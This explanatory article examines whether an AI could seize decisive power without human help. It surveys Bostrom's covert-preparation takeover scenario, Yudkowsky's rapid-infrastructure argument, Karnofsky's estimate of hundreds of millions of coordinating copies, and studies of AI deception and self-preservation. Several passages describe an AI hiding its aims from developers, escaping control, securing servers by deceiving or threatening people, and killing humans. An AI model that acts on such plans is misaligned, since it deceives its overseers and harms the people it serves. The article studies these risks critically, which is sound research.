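# Could an AI gain decisive power by planning and coordination alone, without human cooperation?

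## What it would mean for an AI to gain power without human cooperation

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control that humans cannot reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, traces this worry back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. In many accounts of how a takeover might happen, people play a part. The AI hires contractors, deceives its developers, or advises one side in a war. Some writers think a capable enough AI, or a large enough number of AIs working together, could win without anyone's help because it would plan and coordinate so much better than any human organisation. Others reply that this overrates planning, or underrates how much of the world's armed force and industry still depends on people.

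### The basic terms

Two of the terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". To qualify, a program that beats every human at chess or proves a famous theorem would also have to be far better than people at engineering, strategy, politics and nearly everything else.

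A decisive strategic advantage is "a level of technological and other advantages" that would let an AI "achieve complete world domination". *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) quotes this definition and makes gaining the advantage the fourth of five steps: people build an AI that can improve itself; it does so repeatedly; one or more superintelligences result; they gain a decisive strategic advantage; and they use it to cause a catastrophe. The model separates having the advantage from using it. Having the advantage is likewise distinct from takeover, because an AI might be able to take over and never do so.

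The size of the advantage needed depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be much harder than destruction. An AI that destroyed human civilisation and was destroyed with it would never have held a decisive strategic advantage. More recent writers also apply the term to countries, and some require the advantage to last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which concerns a possible American lead in AI, defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. An AI that won within a week but then shut down because it had no electricity would not meet that definition.

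Official documents tend to use the broader term "loss of control" instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes cases where humans cede control passively, for instance as AI systems gradually gain economic and governmental influence. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared existing definitions and found no agreement even on whether the loss must be permanent. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people who use the phrase usually have in mind a takeover by capable, misaligned AIs.

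An AI system is misaligned if its aims conflict with what its developers or users intend. This does not imply malice. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned an aim that produced the intended behavior during training but not after the coin moved. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that sufficient safety measures might still contain a misaligned system, so misalignment does not necessarily mean loss of control.

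Finally, an agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions itself. It may use software tools or delegate parts of the work to other agents, with little or no human oversight.

### Why rulers have needed followers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to take power, starts from the fact that no one has ever seized or held a state alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers to apply force, civil servants to carry out decisions and a broad workforce to keep the economy going. These people can refuse, and their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been an important check on power. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz occupied Berlin with a brigade of troops and declared a new German government. Trade unions called a general strike, civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's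 orders, and the coup collapsed within days.

Forethought argues that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer who expects the rest of the army not to join a coup has little reason to start one. But coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening, so a would-be ruler needs only part of the army to act and the rest to stay out.

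If robots and drones can fully replace soldiers, and AI systems can replace officials and workers, then a leader who commands those systems no longer has to win anyone over. Strikes lose their force when machines can do the strikers' jobs. After a successful coup, the new ruler could replace even loyal supporters, removing the danger that they later change sides. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, so the risk could arise before an army is fully automated. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post, similarly warns that a state could become less dependent on its people, since robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would balk at, and a government may come to rely more on control of automated infrastructure than on taxes from a broad workforce.

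Forethought's argument depends on AI much more advanced than anything that existed in April 2025, able to do physical as well as mental work. The coup leaders it describes are human, but the study also considers a leader whose AI systems only appear loyal. Such a coup might succeed for a time, until the AI systems took power themselves. An automated army would resist an AI that had gained command of it no more than it would resist a general.

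A coup staged with military AI may not count as an AI acting alone. Forethought describes four ways to stage one: a command structure that gives too much weight to one person's orders, hidden loyalties in the weapons' software, hacking, and the rapid secret construction of a new force. The first three require the state to have already deployed autonomous weapons widely, so humans would have given up their power to refuse before the AI did anything.

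### Four kinds of human cooperation

Every AI depends on the people who built it, so if their work counted as cooperation, no AI could gain power without it. Here, human cooperation means any human action the AI depends on after it begins to pursue goals its developers did not intend. There are four kinds, which differ in what the helpers know and in what would make them stop.

| Kind of cooperation | What the helper knows | What would end it |
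|---|---|---|
| Willing help | That the AI is escaping human control | A change of mind, or arrest |
| Paid or unwitting help | The task, but not the purpose behind it | Learning the purpose, or losing the pay |
| Help obtained by deception | A false story | Discovery of the lie |
| Routine upkeep of power stations, chip plants and data centres | The job, which is the same whoever benefits | A strike, a shutdown order, flight or death |

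Some people might plausibly choose to help an AI gain power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several possible motives: malice, a belief that less human control over AI would be good, and emotional attachment strong enough that some people may want to lift restrictions on AI systems for ethical reasons. It is uncertain how common such people are, or whether they could direct a future system effectively.

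The difference between unwitting and deceived helpers is small. A machinist who makes a part for an anonymous customer is unwitting, but one who makes it because of a forged ministry order is deceived. Threats belong with payment, since both give people a reason to do what they otherwise wouldn't.

Upkeep differs from the other three kinds of help because an AI does not have to ask for it. The others have to come from particular people, any of whom might refuse or report the approach. The crew of a power station already keeps it running for homes and hospitals, and a data centre draws on the same supply. Nobody on the crew has to side with the AI, or even know that it has gone wrong. The crew also cannot easily withdraw this help, because cutting off power to an AI may mean cutting it off for everyone else.

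Suppose that an AI took command of a country's autonomous weapons and defeated every force able to oppose it, without any willing, paid or deceived human helpers. It would still be running on chips in data centres, and if the people who maintain those buildings and the power stations that supply them walked away, it would eventually stop as equipment failed. It could force those people to work, leave them alone and rely on them to carry on, or replace them with machines. Only the last option would free it of human cooperation altogether. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems with enough physical infrastructure to survive and grow if all humans were gone.

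Disputes about whether an AI could win "alone" often depend on which helpers people count. One example is an argument about the Spanish conquest of the Americas in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter about decisive strategic advantage. One commenter offered Cortés and Pizarro as examples of such an advantage, since each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Another objected that the real number was far larger because many local rebels had joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for the forecasting scenario "AI 2027", replied years later that an AI would have such allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge.

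If Kokotajlo is right about the Spanish, they had a decisive strategic advantage while depending on human cooperation. Bostrom's definition allows this. So an argument that an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage doesn't establish that it could do so without human cooperation, though readers can easily confuse the two claims.

### Three claims

The idea that an AI could take power by planning and coordination alone contains three claims:

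1. An AI could win without human help, meaning that it could defeat or disable all effective opposition with no willing, paid or deceived helpers.
2. It could keep running afterwards without human labour.
3. It would choose this route over one that used people.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. An AI could be capable of defeating every human force and still need human electricians for decades. Automated mines and factories could be capable of sustaining AI systems indefinitely while human armies could still shut them down. An AI that could both win and survive alone might hire people anyway, because that would be quicker or attract less attention. An AI might also overestimate its chances, act alone and lose.

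The claims need different evidence. Whether an AI could win depends on how well it plans, how well many copies or agents coordinate, and who holds the weapons. Whether it could survive depends mostly on robots, energy and chip manufacture. Which route it would choose depends on its aims and on what it would lose by taking each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a related distinction between the capability to undermine human control, the propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. It attributes expert disagreement about loss of control to disagreement about all three.

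The answers also affect which precautions are worth taking. If an AI had to recruit, pay or deceive people, those people could refuse or raise the alarm, much as people did to stop Kapp. If it needed people only for upkeep, only those who run power stations, chip plants and data centres could stop it this way, and they would have to realise in time that their work was helping it gain power.

All three claims depend on the assumption that some AI would seek power against its developers' wishes. There is some evidence for this, but it is limited. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the studies rather than a probability. None of the studies scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real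 deployment, and they covered only systems up to mid-2025, which newer models have since surpassed.

### The main views

Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that a single superintelligence could out-plan humanity; in the scenario in Bostrom's book, it prepares in secret before acting openly. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thinks superintelligence is unnecessary and that a very large number of AIs of roughly human ability would be enough if they worked together. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman hold that planning further ahead soon stops being useful, for machines as well as people. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on KatjaGrace's post, thought AI was better suited to production than to war. He also thought that, barring a sudden jump in ability,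 a dominant AI firm would be more likely to have its assets seized by force than to get away with plundering the rest of the world. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites slow progress in robotics as a reason to doubt that AI will soon make weapons fast enough to yield a decisive strategic advantage. Cotra's work addresses a separate question, when AI could survive without human labour. Kokotajlo's reply about the Spanish suggests he thinks a takeover might well run through human factions. The philosopher Toby Ord also stresses persuasion, observing that the most damaging people in history gained control of large parts of the world through words rather than physical strength.

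## The view that a superintelligence could out-plan humanity

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both start by comparing species. Human brains differ only modestly from those of other apes, yet chimpanzees now survive mostly where humans let them. If a modest advantage in thinking gave one species so much power over another, a machine with a much larger advantage might gain similar power over humans. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* places both writers among those who think AI could gain that advantage quickly. It separates two questions they have to answer: how much more capable than humans an AI could become, and how much time and how many resources that would take.

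Bostrom likens a superintelligence facing humans to a human facing a mouse. The computer scientist Ernest Davis rejected this comparison in a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*. Davis pointed out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without a comparable gain in power, and asked whether a superintelligence might be more like an elephant facing a mouse. One commenter on the post added that people 20,000 years ago had far less power than people today, although human intelligence has changed too little since then to explain the difference. The difference came from the growing stock of knowledge that each generation passed on. This is a good point about human history, but it gives limited comfort about AI, because a system trained on human writing starts with much of that stock.

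### Bostrom's six superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world, rather than treating intelligence as a single quantity. The right-hand column below applies the four kinds of human cooperation to his list.

| Superpower | What the AI would use it for | Human cooperation involved |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Upkeep of its computers |
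| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | None in itself; depends on the plan |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control, winning support, steering people's decisions | Willing and deceived help |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure; escaping control | Upkeep of whatever it steals |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance and space transport | Paid or deceived builders, until machines can build |
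| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover | Customers and paid workers |

An AI would not have to start with all six. One that was very good at AI research, for example, could give itself social skills.

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. By definition, an AI with the strategising superpower can out-plan humanity. Whether any AI would ever have this superpower is an open question. An AI that was a better strategist than any single general or minister would still fall well short of it.

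Bostrom also considers how capable a "wise singleton" would need to be to take over much of the accessible universe. A wise singleton is an agent that is patient, careful about threats to its existence, free of internal conflict and without opponents. He thinks present human intelligence would be enough. If so, impatience and fighting one another hold humans back more than a lack of intelligence does. But an AI that arose in a world full of humans would have opponents, and we can infer little from his argument about how it would get rid of them.

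### The takeover scenario, phase by phase

The scenario in the book has four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly good at improving itself. Their work comes too early to count as human cooperation.

In the next phase, recursive self-improvement, the AI does most of the work of improving itself and becomes strongly superintelligent. It still needs people to supply electricity and replace failed parts, and it needs its developers to leave it running. They do so without knowing where the process is heading, and if the AI is already hiding its aims, it is deceiving them.

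Deception is central to the third phase, covert preparation. The AI works out a robust long-term plan and pretends to share its developers' aims so that they do not shut it down. If necessary, it escapes their control. Social manipulation and economic productivity are most useful in this phase, and both rely on people.

The overt implementation phase begins when the AI is strong enough to stop hiding. It may start by killing humans to remove opposition. That would also end human maintenance of its equipment, so by the end of the covert phase the AI would need machines that could do the work of power-station crews, or the ability to build them before its equipment failed.

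Bostrom's AI therefore does without people only at the end, after using them for a long time. He concludes, "without knowing anything about the detailed means", that a superintelligence would probably remake the world to suit its own goals. This assumes that the AI has no intellectual peers and that humans have not arranged effective safety measures in advance.

### Yudkowsky's argument from speed

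Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, considers how long the AI would need people. Human neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, vastly slower than electronic circuits. If an AI thought a million times faster than a person, it would get about 19,000 years of thinking time in one week. Relying on people to act for it would be extremely slow by comparison. Yudkowsky therefore expects it to seek "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the physical world at large scale and at its own pace. His main example is a speculative technology in which machines build things at the scale of molecules, including more such machines.

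In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI would at first depend on existing businesses and the people who work in them. Once it had fast infrastructure of its own, it would have no use for robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure, because it could rearrange matter directly. He imagined this taking about a week after the AI solved the main scientific problem, but said the scenario was only one he had thought up. He expected a smarter planner to find a better route, and to switch routes if one was blocked.

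His second reason for assuming such extreme power was that he considered it a cautious assumption for engineers. If an AI would harm people given unlimited power, he thought, its design is wrong whether or not it ever gets that power. This is sensible advice for a designer, but it isn't evidence that an AI would become so powerful.

Yudkowsky told a shorter version of the story in 2022. *Contra EY*, a forum post written in reply, quotes it at length. The AI places an order with commercial firms and bribes or persuades one person, who doesn't know an AI is involved, to do a small job. So even this scenario, perhaps the best known in which an AI wins through technology, begins with paid and unwitting human help. The AI needs less help than in Bostrom's scenario, and needs it for less time.

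*If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) presents the latest form of the argument to a general audience. According to the publisher's description, a superintelligence would defeat humanity "as easily as modern algorithms crush the world's best humans at chess". The relevant chapter is Chapter 6, "We'd Lose". An online supplement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Nate Soares is president, lists questions the chapter takes up, including how an AI could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer and whether it would need a long time to gain a decisive technological advantage (*Resources for Chapter 6*).

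Soares thinks an AI could kill people without hating them. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), he said that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. A 2025 Lawfare critique called the book's central thesis unproven and found three questions unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI that tried to overthrow humanity would succeed.

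### The chess argument

Critics often ask exactly how the AI would win. Yudkowsky answers that one can predict the winner of a contest without predicting the moves. Suppose a weak player watches Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. The weak player cannot predict Kasparov's next move, and if asked to guess, would name the best move he or she could find, just as for the other grandmaster. But because the weak player believes Kasparov is stronger, he or she can still predict that Kasparov will win, and that prediction would be wrong if the game ended any other way.

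Yudkowsky also gives a more ordinary example, in which a local friend drives a visitor to the airport in a strange city. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but can predict where the car will end up, because the friend knows the way and wants to get there. In both examples, the prediction depends on knowing someone's goal and that they can reach it.

A superintelligence might find a route to power that its critics have not considered. Showing that five particular routes would fail therefore does not show that it would fail, though critics often make this mistake. Similarly, someone in the eleventh century who received plans for an air conditioner could build it correctly and still be surprised when cold air came out, because nobody then knew the relation between pressure and temperature that it relies on.

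But people are confident about Kasparov because he has a long record of beating strong players at this particular game. No AI has a record of taking over a world. The argument also has to survive several differences between chess and a struggle for power:

- **Hidden information.** Both chess players can see the whole board. An AI planning a takeover would not know everything its opponents knew, including what they had noticed about it. Poker is a better comparison here. A stronger poker player wins over many hands but often loses a single one, and an AI caught in its first attempt might not get a second. On the other hand, if the AI could prepare in secret, its opponents might not know that they were playing.
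- **No fixed rules.** This helps the cleverer side, which can use moves the other has never imagined. But people can change the game too. When commenters on *Superintelligence 8* discussed an AI that came to own much of the world by trading shares, one replied that governments would simply close the electronic markets. Anyone who wanted to buy stock would have to turn up in person and sign on paper.
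- **Unequal starting forces.** Chess players begin with equal armies. Take away enough of Kasparov's pieces and an ordinary club player will beat him. Humans would begin with nearly all the weapons, factories and power stations, and an AI perhaps with some computers and a bank account.

The last of these seems the most serious. Skill can make up for a material disadvantage, but how much depends on the game. In chess, people can find out by playing thousands of games at different handicaps, but nobody can do that for a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence. The chess argument is a reason not to dismiss the danger just because no one can describe the winning plan, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a superintelligence would be to win.

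The chess analogy also doesn't support the idea that the AI would win without human help. If nobody can predict the AI's moves, nobody can rule out that some of them will involve people. Kasparov uses whichever piece is best placed, and an AI's best option might often be to use a person.

### Strategic skill rather than general ability

Much of what a superintelligence could do would be of no use in a takeover. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, another forum post, proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents instead, meaning AI agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The skills involved are those of outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen:

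- modelling and predicting the world, especially individual people and groups;
- persuading, manipulating, delegating and building coalitions;
- making robust plans and acquiring resources over a period of years, and adjusting as things change.

According to the post, AI agents will not pose a risk to human survival until they reach human level at these skills, but they probably will soon afterwards. An AI could reach that level without general intelligence. For example, if it could not solve a Rubik's cube with its own manipulators, it could pay or persuade someone who could. An AI could also be far better than people at AI research and still lack strategic skill. If it improved itself very quickly inside a data centre, it would have little chance to learn about people by interacting with them, although the post describes this as unlikely.

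The proposal has an advantage over "superintelligence" as a warning sign because it focuses on the abilities that bear on power. In the comments, one reader objected that humanity would surely not have lost the moment someone switched on a badly designed agent running on a laptop with almost no money. The reply was that strategic ability depends on an agent's situation, so an agent on a laptop would count only if it had the resources to act as effectively as the most capable human groups. This answers the objection, but it makes resources part of the definition, so one can no longer say that planning ability alone would be enough.

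Another reader pointed out that people will have AI tools too. If those tools make human groups better strategists, the standard for "superhuman" keeps rising, and AI agents might never reach it. The post's author accepted that this could happen but had little hope that it would, because AI systems could also use most of the improvements available to people, except perhaps brain implants.

This takeover would rely more on people than the one in Yudkowsky's scenario, because the agent would out-plan humanity by getting people to carry out its plans. Two of the three groups of skills are largely about dealing with people, and the post expects humans to be "more like pawns than players" until machines can replace their physical labor.

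### Would experiments slow it down?

New technology needs testing, and thinking faster doesn't make a test finish sooner. *Contra EY* makes this objection to Yudkowsky in detail. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, but its engineers were improving on decades of earlier work. Technologies without such a foundation took much longer. Forty years passed between Einstein's first paper on relativity and the atomic bomb, and 36 between the first synthesis of messenger RNA and the first mass-produced vaccine made with it. In the meantime, the AI would need people to do its laboratory work. The post estimates that it would take at least 30 years before an AI could comfortably rely on robots instead of people for its supply chain.

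These figures probably overstate the delay. For most of those forty years nobody was trying to build an atomic bomb, and once scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, building one took less than seven years. The post also gives 27 years between the Wright brothers' first work and the first mass-produced aeroplane, although factories made tens of thousands of aeroplanes during the First World War. Long histories of invention include years when money was short, demand was low or the right people were busy with something else, so they do not show how quickly a determined, well-funded project could have gone. Still, even seven years is far longer than Yudkowsky's week.

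MIRI's *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another supplement to the book, concedes part of the objection, that a civilisation that thought a thousand times faster than humans would not necessarily invent things a thousand times faster. The page compares this to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop stays the same, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster.

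Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, describes how much a project speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction *f* of a project's time is spent on thinking, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. This speedup can never exceed 1 / (1 − *f*), however large *s* is. If thinking took up 90 per cent of a 20-year project and experiments the rest, an infinitely fast thinker would still need two years.

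MIRI replies that the time spent on experiments is not fixed. A better thinker could get answers out of old data, or replace a slow test with a faster one. It could run many rough tests in parallel, or combine several in one and separate the results afterwards. It could build faster equipment, and it could sometimes skip a test by making a device that would work whichever of its best guesses was right. Human engineers already do some of this. They experiment constantly with software, where mistakes are easy to fix, but spend years refining a space probe before launch because it is hard to fix afterwards.

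Two of MIRI's historical examples are weaker than they first appear. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and mapped most of the genome in its last two years. That shows how much a better method can achieve, but the project still took thirteen years. Einstein completed the general theory of relativity in 1915, and new observations during a solar eclipse first confirmed it in 1919. MIRI says that careful thinkers could have accepted it earlier, because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. But astronomers had been measuring the planets for centuries, while someone inventing a new kind of machine usually has no comparable data about how it will fail.

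The objection makes a one-week takeover hard to believe, but given the reply, it is also hard to defend a minimum of thirty years. The timing depends heavily on which technology the AI needs and how much of the relevant data people have already collected.

A simpler reply is that, even if the AI could not reduce the number of experiments, it could get people to do the laboratory work. A commenter at Understanding AI, arguing that AI could be dangerous even if a shortage of data limited each copy, suggested that it could pay or persuade people "to be its hands". Daniel Kokotajlo, in an interview summarised by Rodriguez, expects superintelligences to build a robot economy within months, perhaps with unskilled workers following their instructions at first. Both suggestions make a takeover more plausible, but both involve human help. Slower experiments would make the AI need these people for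 longer, giving them more chances to notice something wrong.

### Would rivals keep pace?

Bostrom's conclusion applies to a superintelligence without peers. If several companies or countries had systems of similar ability, a system that was slightly ahead might be unable to dominate the others.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were already debating in 2008 whether one AI system would pull ahead of the others, in *Sustained Strong Recursion* and the posts that followed it. Yudkowsky argued that AIs with different designs could not easily share what they had learned, because each would represent its knowledge in its own way. One system could then improve itself rapidly while the rest fell behind. Hanson expected leaks and shared standards to keep competing projects fairly close. He replied that inventors who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that can build on one another's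 improvements.

Later developments don't clearly favour either of them. Hanson dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, but developers have since made their greatest progress in roughly that way. The data consists largely of human writing, however, so Hanson was right that AI would have to inherit a great deal from human culture. Much of that writing is available to every developer, which makes it harder for one to get far ahead of the others.

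*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, reviews Bostrom's reasons for expecting a single winner. An AI's parts can share one goal, so it avoids the disloyalty and waste of large human organisations and can keep its discoveries secret. Wu accepts much of this but denies that it guarantees a single winner. Rivals can make the same discovery independently, since they work from the same published science. The leader's progress may slow while theirs continues. They also need only enough power to resist the leader, which is less than the leader needs to defeat all of them.

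Wu's main example is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 to 1949 and did not give the United States control of the world. But the United States did not attempt world conquest in those years, so the example cannot show whether a determined attempt would have succeeded. Bostrom would add that an AI might lack the doubts and internal disagreements that restrain human governments.

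Defence can be harder than attack. Yudkowsky noted that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and that no shield can stop a nuclear explosion. Countries instead protect themselves by threatening to retaliate. Rival AIs might do the same, but only if they survived the first attack.

The most important unknown is how fast AI would be improving. If AI ability doubles every year, a leader three months ahead of its rival is about 1.2 times as capable, but if it doubles every week, the leader is about 8,000 times as capable. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has a scale on which twice the ability means twice the power. But they show why people who expect rapid self-improvement worry about a single AI, while others expect a balance among several. Slow experiments would favour the balance, because if it took years to turn a scientific lead into weapons or factories, rivals would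 have that time to respond.

Humans could lose control even if several AIs balanced one another. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes between a world with one dominant AI, an "AI-oligopoly" in which a few AIs compete in a fairly stable way, and a world with almost infinitely many AIs. No AI in an oligopoly would have a decisive strategic advantage over the others, but together they might have one over humanity. Wu thinks several competing AIs would be safer for people than a single one, partly because some might block another's attempt to exterminate humanity. But in the worst case Wu describes, the competing AIs jointly rule the world and keep humans as slaves for as long as human labour is useful.

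## The view that many coordinated AIs of human ability would be enough

Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs could win by numbers rather than superior intelligence. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument is partly for readers who doubt that extra intelligence would bring much extra power. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he advises such readers to forget about superintelligence altogether. He thinks the whole case for concern works with AIs that never surpass the most capable humans, because an AI, unlike a person, can be copied.

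In the post, Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it, and asks only whether they would succeed. He compares the AIs to a huge, growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

### How many copies the hardware could run

Training an AI takes far more computing than running it afterwards, so a company that has just trained one owns enough hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimated how many with figures adapted from Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecasts AI's computing needs partly from those of the brain. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second:

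10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years of work by a single copy. If the training run lasted a year, the same machines could run 300 million copies at once. If it lasted three months, the machines would have to be four times as powerful and could run 1.2 billion copies.

Three hundred million copies would be over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

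Karnofsky assumed that the AI would arrive around 2036, as a single system able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. He also assumed that running it would take a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, and that its training run would be ten times larger than the report expected to be possible by 2036. Using the report's figures for both reduces the number of copies to about 3 million. However, he notes that the report's central assumptions taken together, which include a later date and a much larger training run, would give more copies than his own.

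Later estimates start from real hardware. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) combines two methods. One compares the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI's models produced each day with the number a person "processes" in a working day, about 240,000. The other uses the number of tokens a model needs to finish a task that takes a person an hour. Together they give about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to 300 million, and only for tasks that AI could already do. Dividing the computing power of the same hardware by the estimated computing power of a brain, which is closer to Karnofsky's method, gives only about 100,000.

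Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents could run on all the AI chips made from 2025 to 2027. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits chip production, so they estimate the number of chips from projected memory shipments, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents at once, using the most capable models. A cheaper Chinese model would allow about 1.9 billion.

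| Estimate | Hardware counted | AIs running at once |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | What it takes to train the first human-level AI, around 2036 | About 300 million, for a year |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | About 7 million human equivalents |
| Li and Bye | All AI chips made in 2025–2027 | 33–171 million, or 1.9 billion of a cheaper model |

According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Karnofsky's numbers no longer look extravagant, and capacity may reach them years before 2036. But he counted the hardware used for one training run, which one company would control, whereas Li and Bye count the whole world's hardware. The agents they count are also sessions of 2026 models, which do some work very well and other work badly.

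One commenter on a forum copy of Karnofsky's post suggested a way to check his figure without guessing about brains. The computing used to train a language model could generate about as much text as the model was trained on, to within a factor of ten. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, that would be about 83 million human working days of output, or some 330,000 working years, which is a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. Unless training runs grow enormously, an AI population in the hundreds of millions would have to be spread over many data centres, and probably over many owners.

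Karnofsky says that what matters is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans", but this holds only if the AIs are on the same side. Even a large majority can lose if its members don't act together. In the early twentieth century, about a thousand members of the Indian Civil Service administered some 300 million people for Britain. They had an army and a large Indian staff, and the people they ruled found it hard to act together.

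### What the copies would do with their numbers

Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to shut down the servers would make things harder for the AIs. He expects the AIs to avoid open trouble until they had a good chance of winning, as most people do before a revolution. In the meantime, companies would keep creating more AIs because the AIs were profitable. The AIs would also need at least one "headquarters", meaning property and servers where they could work without being switched off. He suggests they might get one by persuading, deceiving or threatening people into holding it for them, or by misleading a company about what its own servers were doing.

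He thinks holding back human-level AI would not necessarily help. If companies ran only a few such systems, the world would still be full of computers that could run more, which he describes in the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI might find a few human allies, earn money and rent enough machines to run many copies of itself.

In both versions, the AIs get help from people, some willing, some paid and some deceived. Karnofsky's argument therefore supports the idea that human-level intelligence could be enough much more strongly than the idea that AIs could win without human help. Another commenter pointed out that needing human allies could divide the AIs, because people able to help are scarce and rival AIs would compete for them.

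### Why AIs might coordinate better than people

Karnofsky says little about how the copies would coordinate, except that they could email one another. The argument that they would coordinate well is based on several differences between software and employees.

An AI developer can copy its best system as often as its hardware allows, and each copy has every skill the original had. An organisation that wants another thousand good human engineers has to find, hire and train them, and their abilities will vary. The copies might also share what they learn. Epoch AI notes that if millions of digital workers learned from their work and shared the results, they would accumulate knowledge much faster than humans do.

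The copies may also think faster than humans. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of its computing power. At that speed, the copies could hold an hour's meeting in 72 seconds, so they could revise a plan several times before their human opponents had gathered to discuss it.

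AI agents can also work around the clock. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes up about 40, which is why Li and Bye equate their 33 to 171 million agents with 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The agents don't have to hand work over between shifts, and projects don't lose knowledge of their history because someone resigns partway through.

Communicating is also easier for AIs than for people. In a large company, each layer of management condenses what it hears before passing it up, and much is lost. An AI can read a long report in seconds, and one copy can give another the complete record of its work. But 300 million copies could not all talk to one another, because there would be about 4.5 × 10^16 possible pairs. They would need departments and chains of command, which opponents could disrupt.

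Finally, copies with the same training can often predict one another without communicating. If two identical AIs with the same information lost contact in a strange city and had to find each other, they would tend to go to the same place. This similarity doesn't help them divide work, since if every copy goes to the most important job, the other jobs remain undone. The copies would need some difference between them, such as a number assigned to each, to decide who does what.

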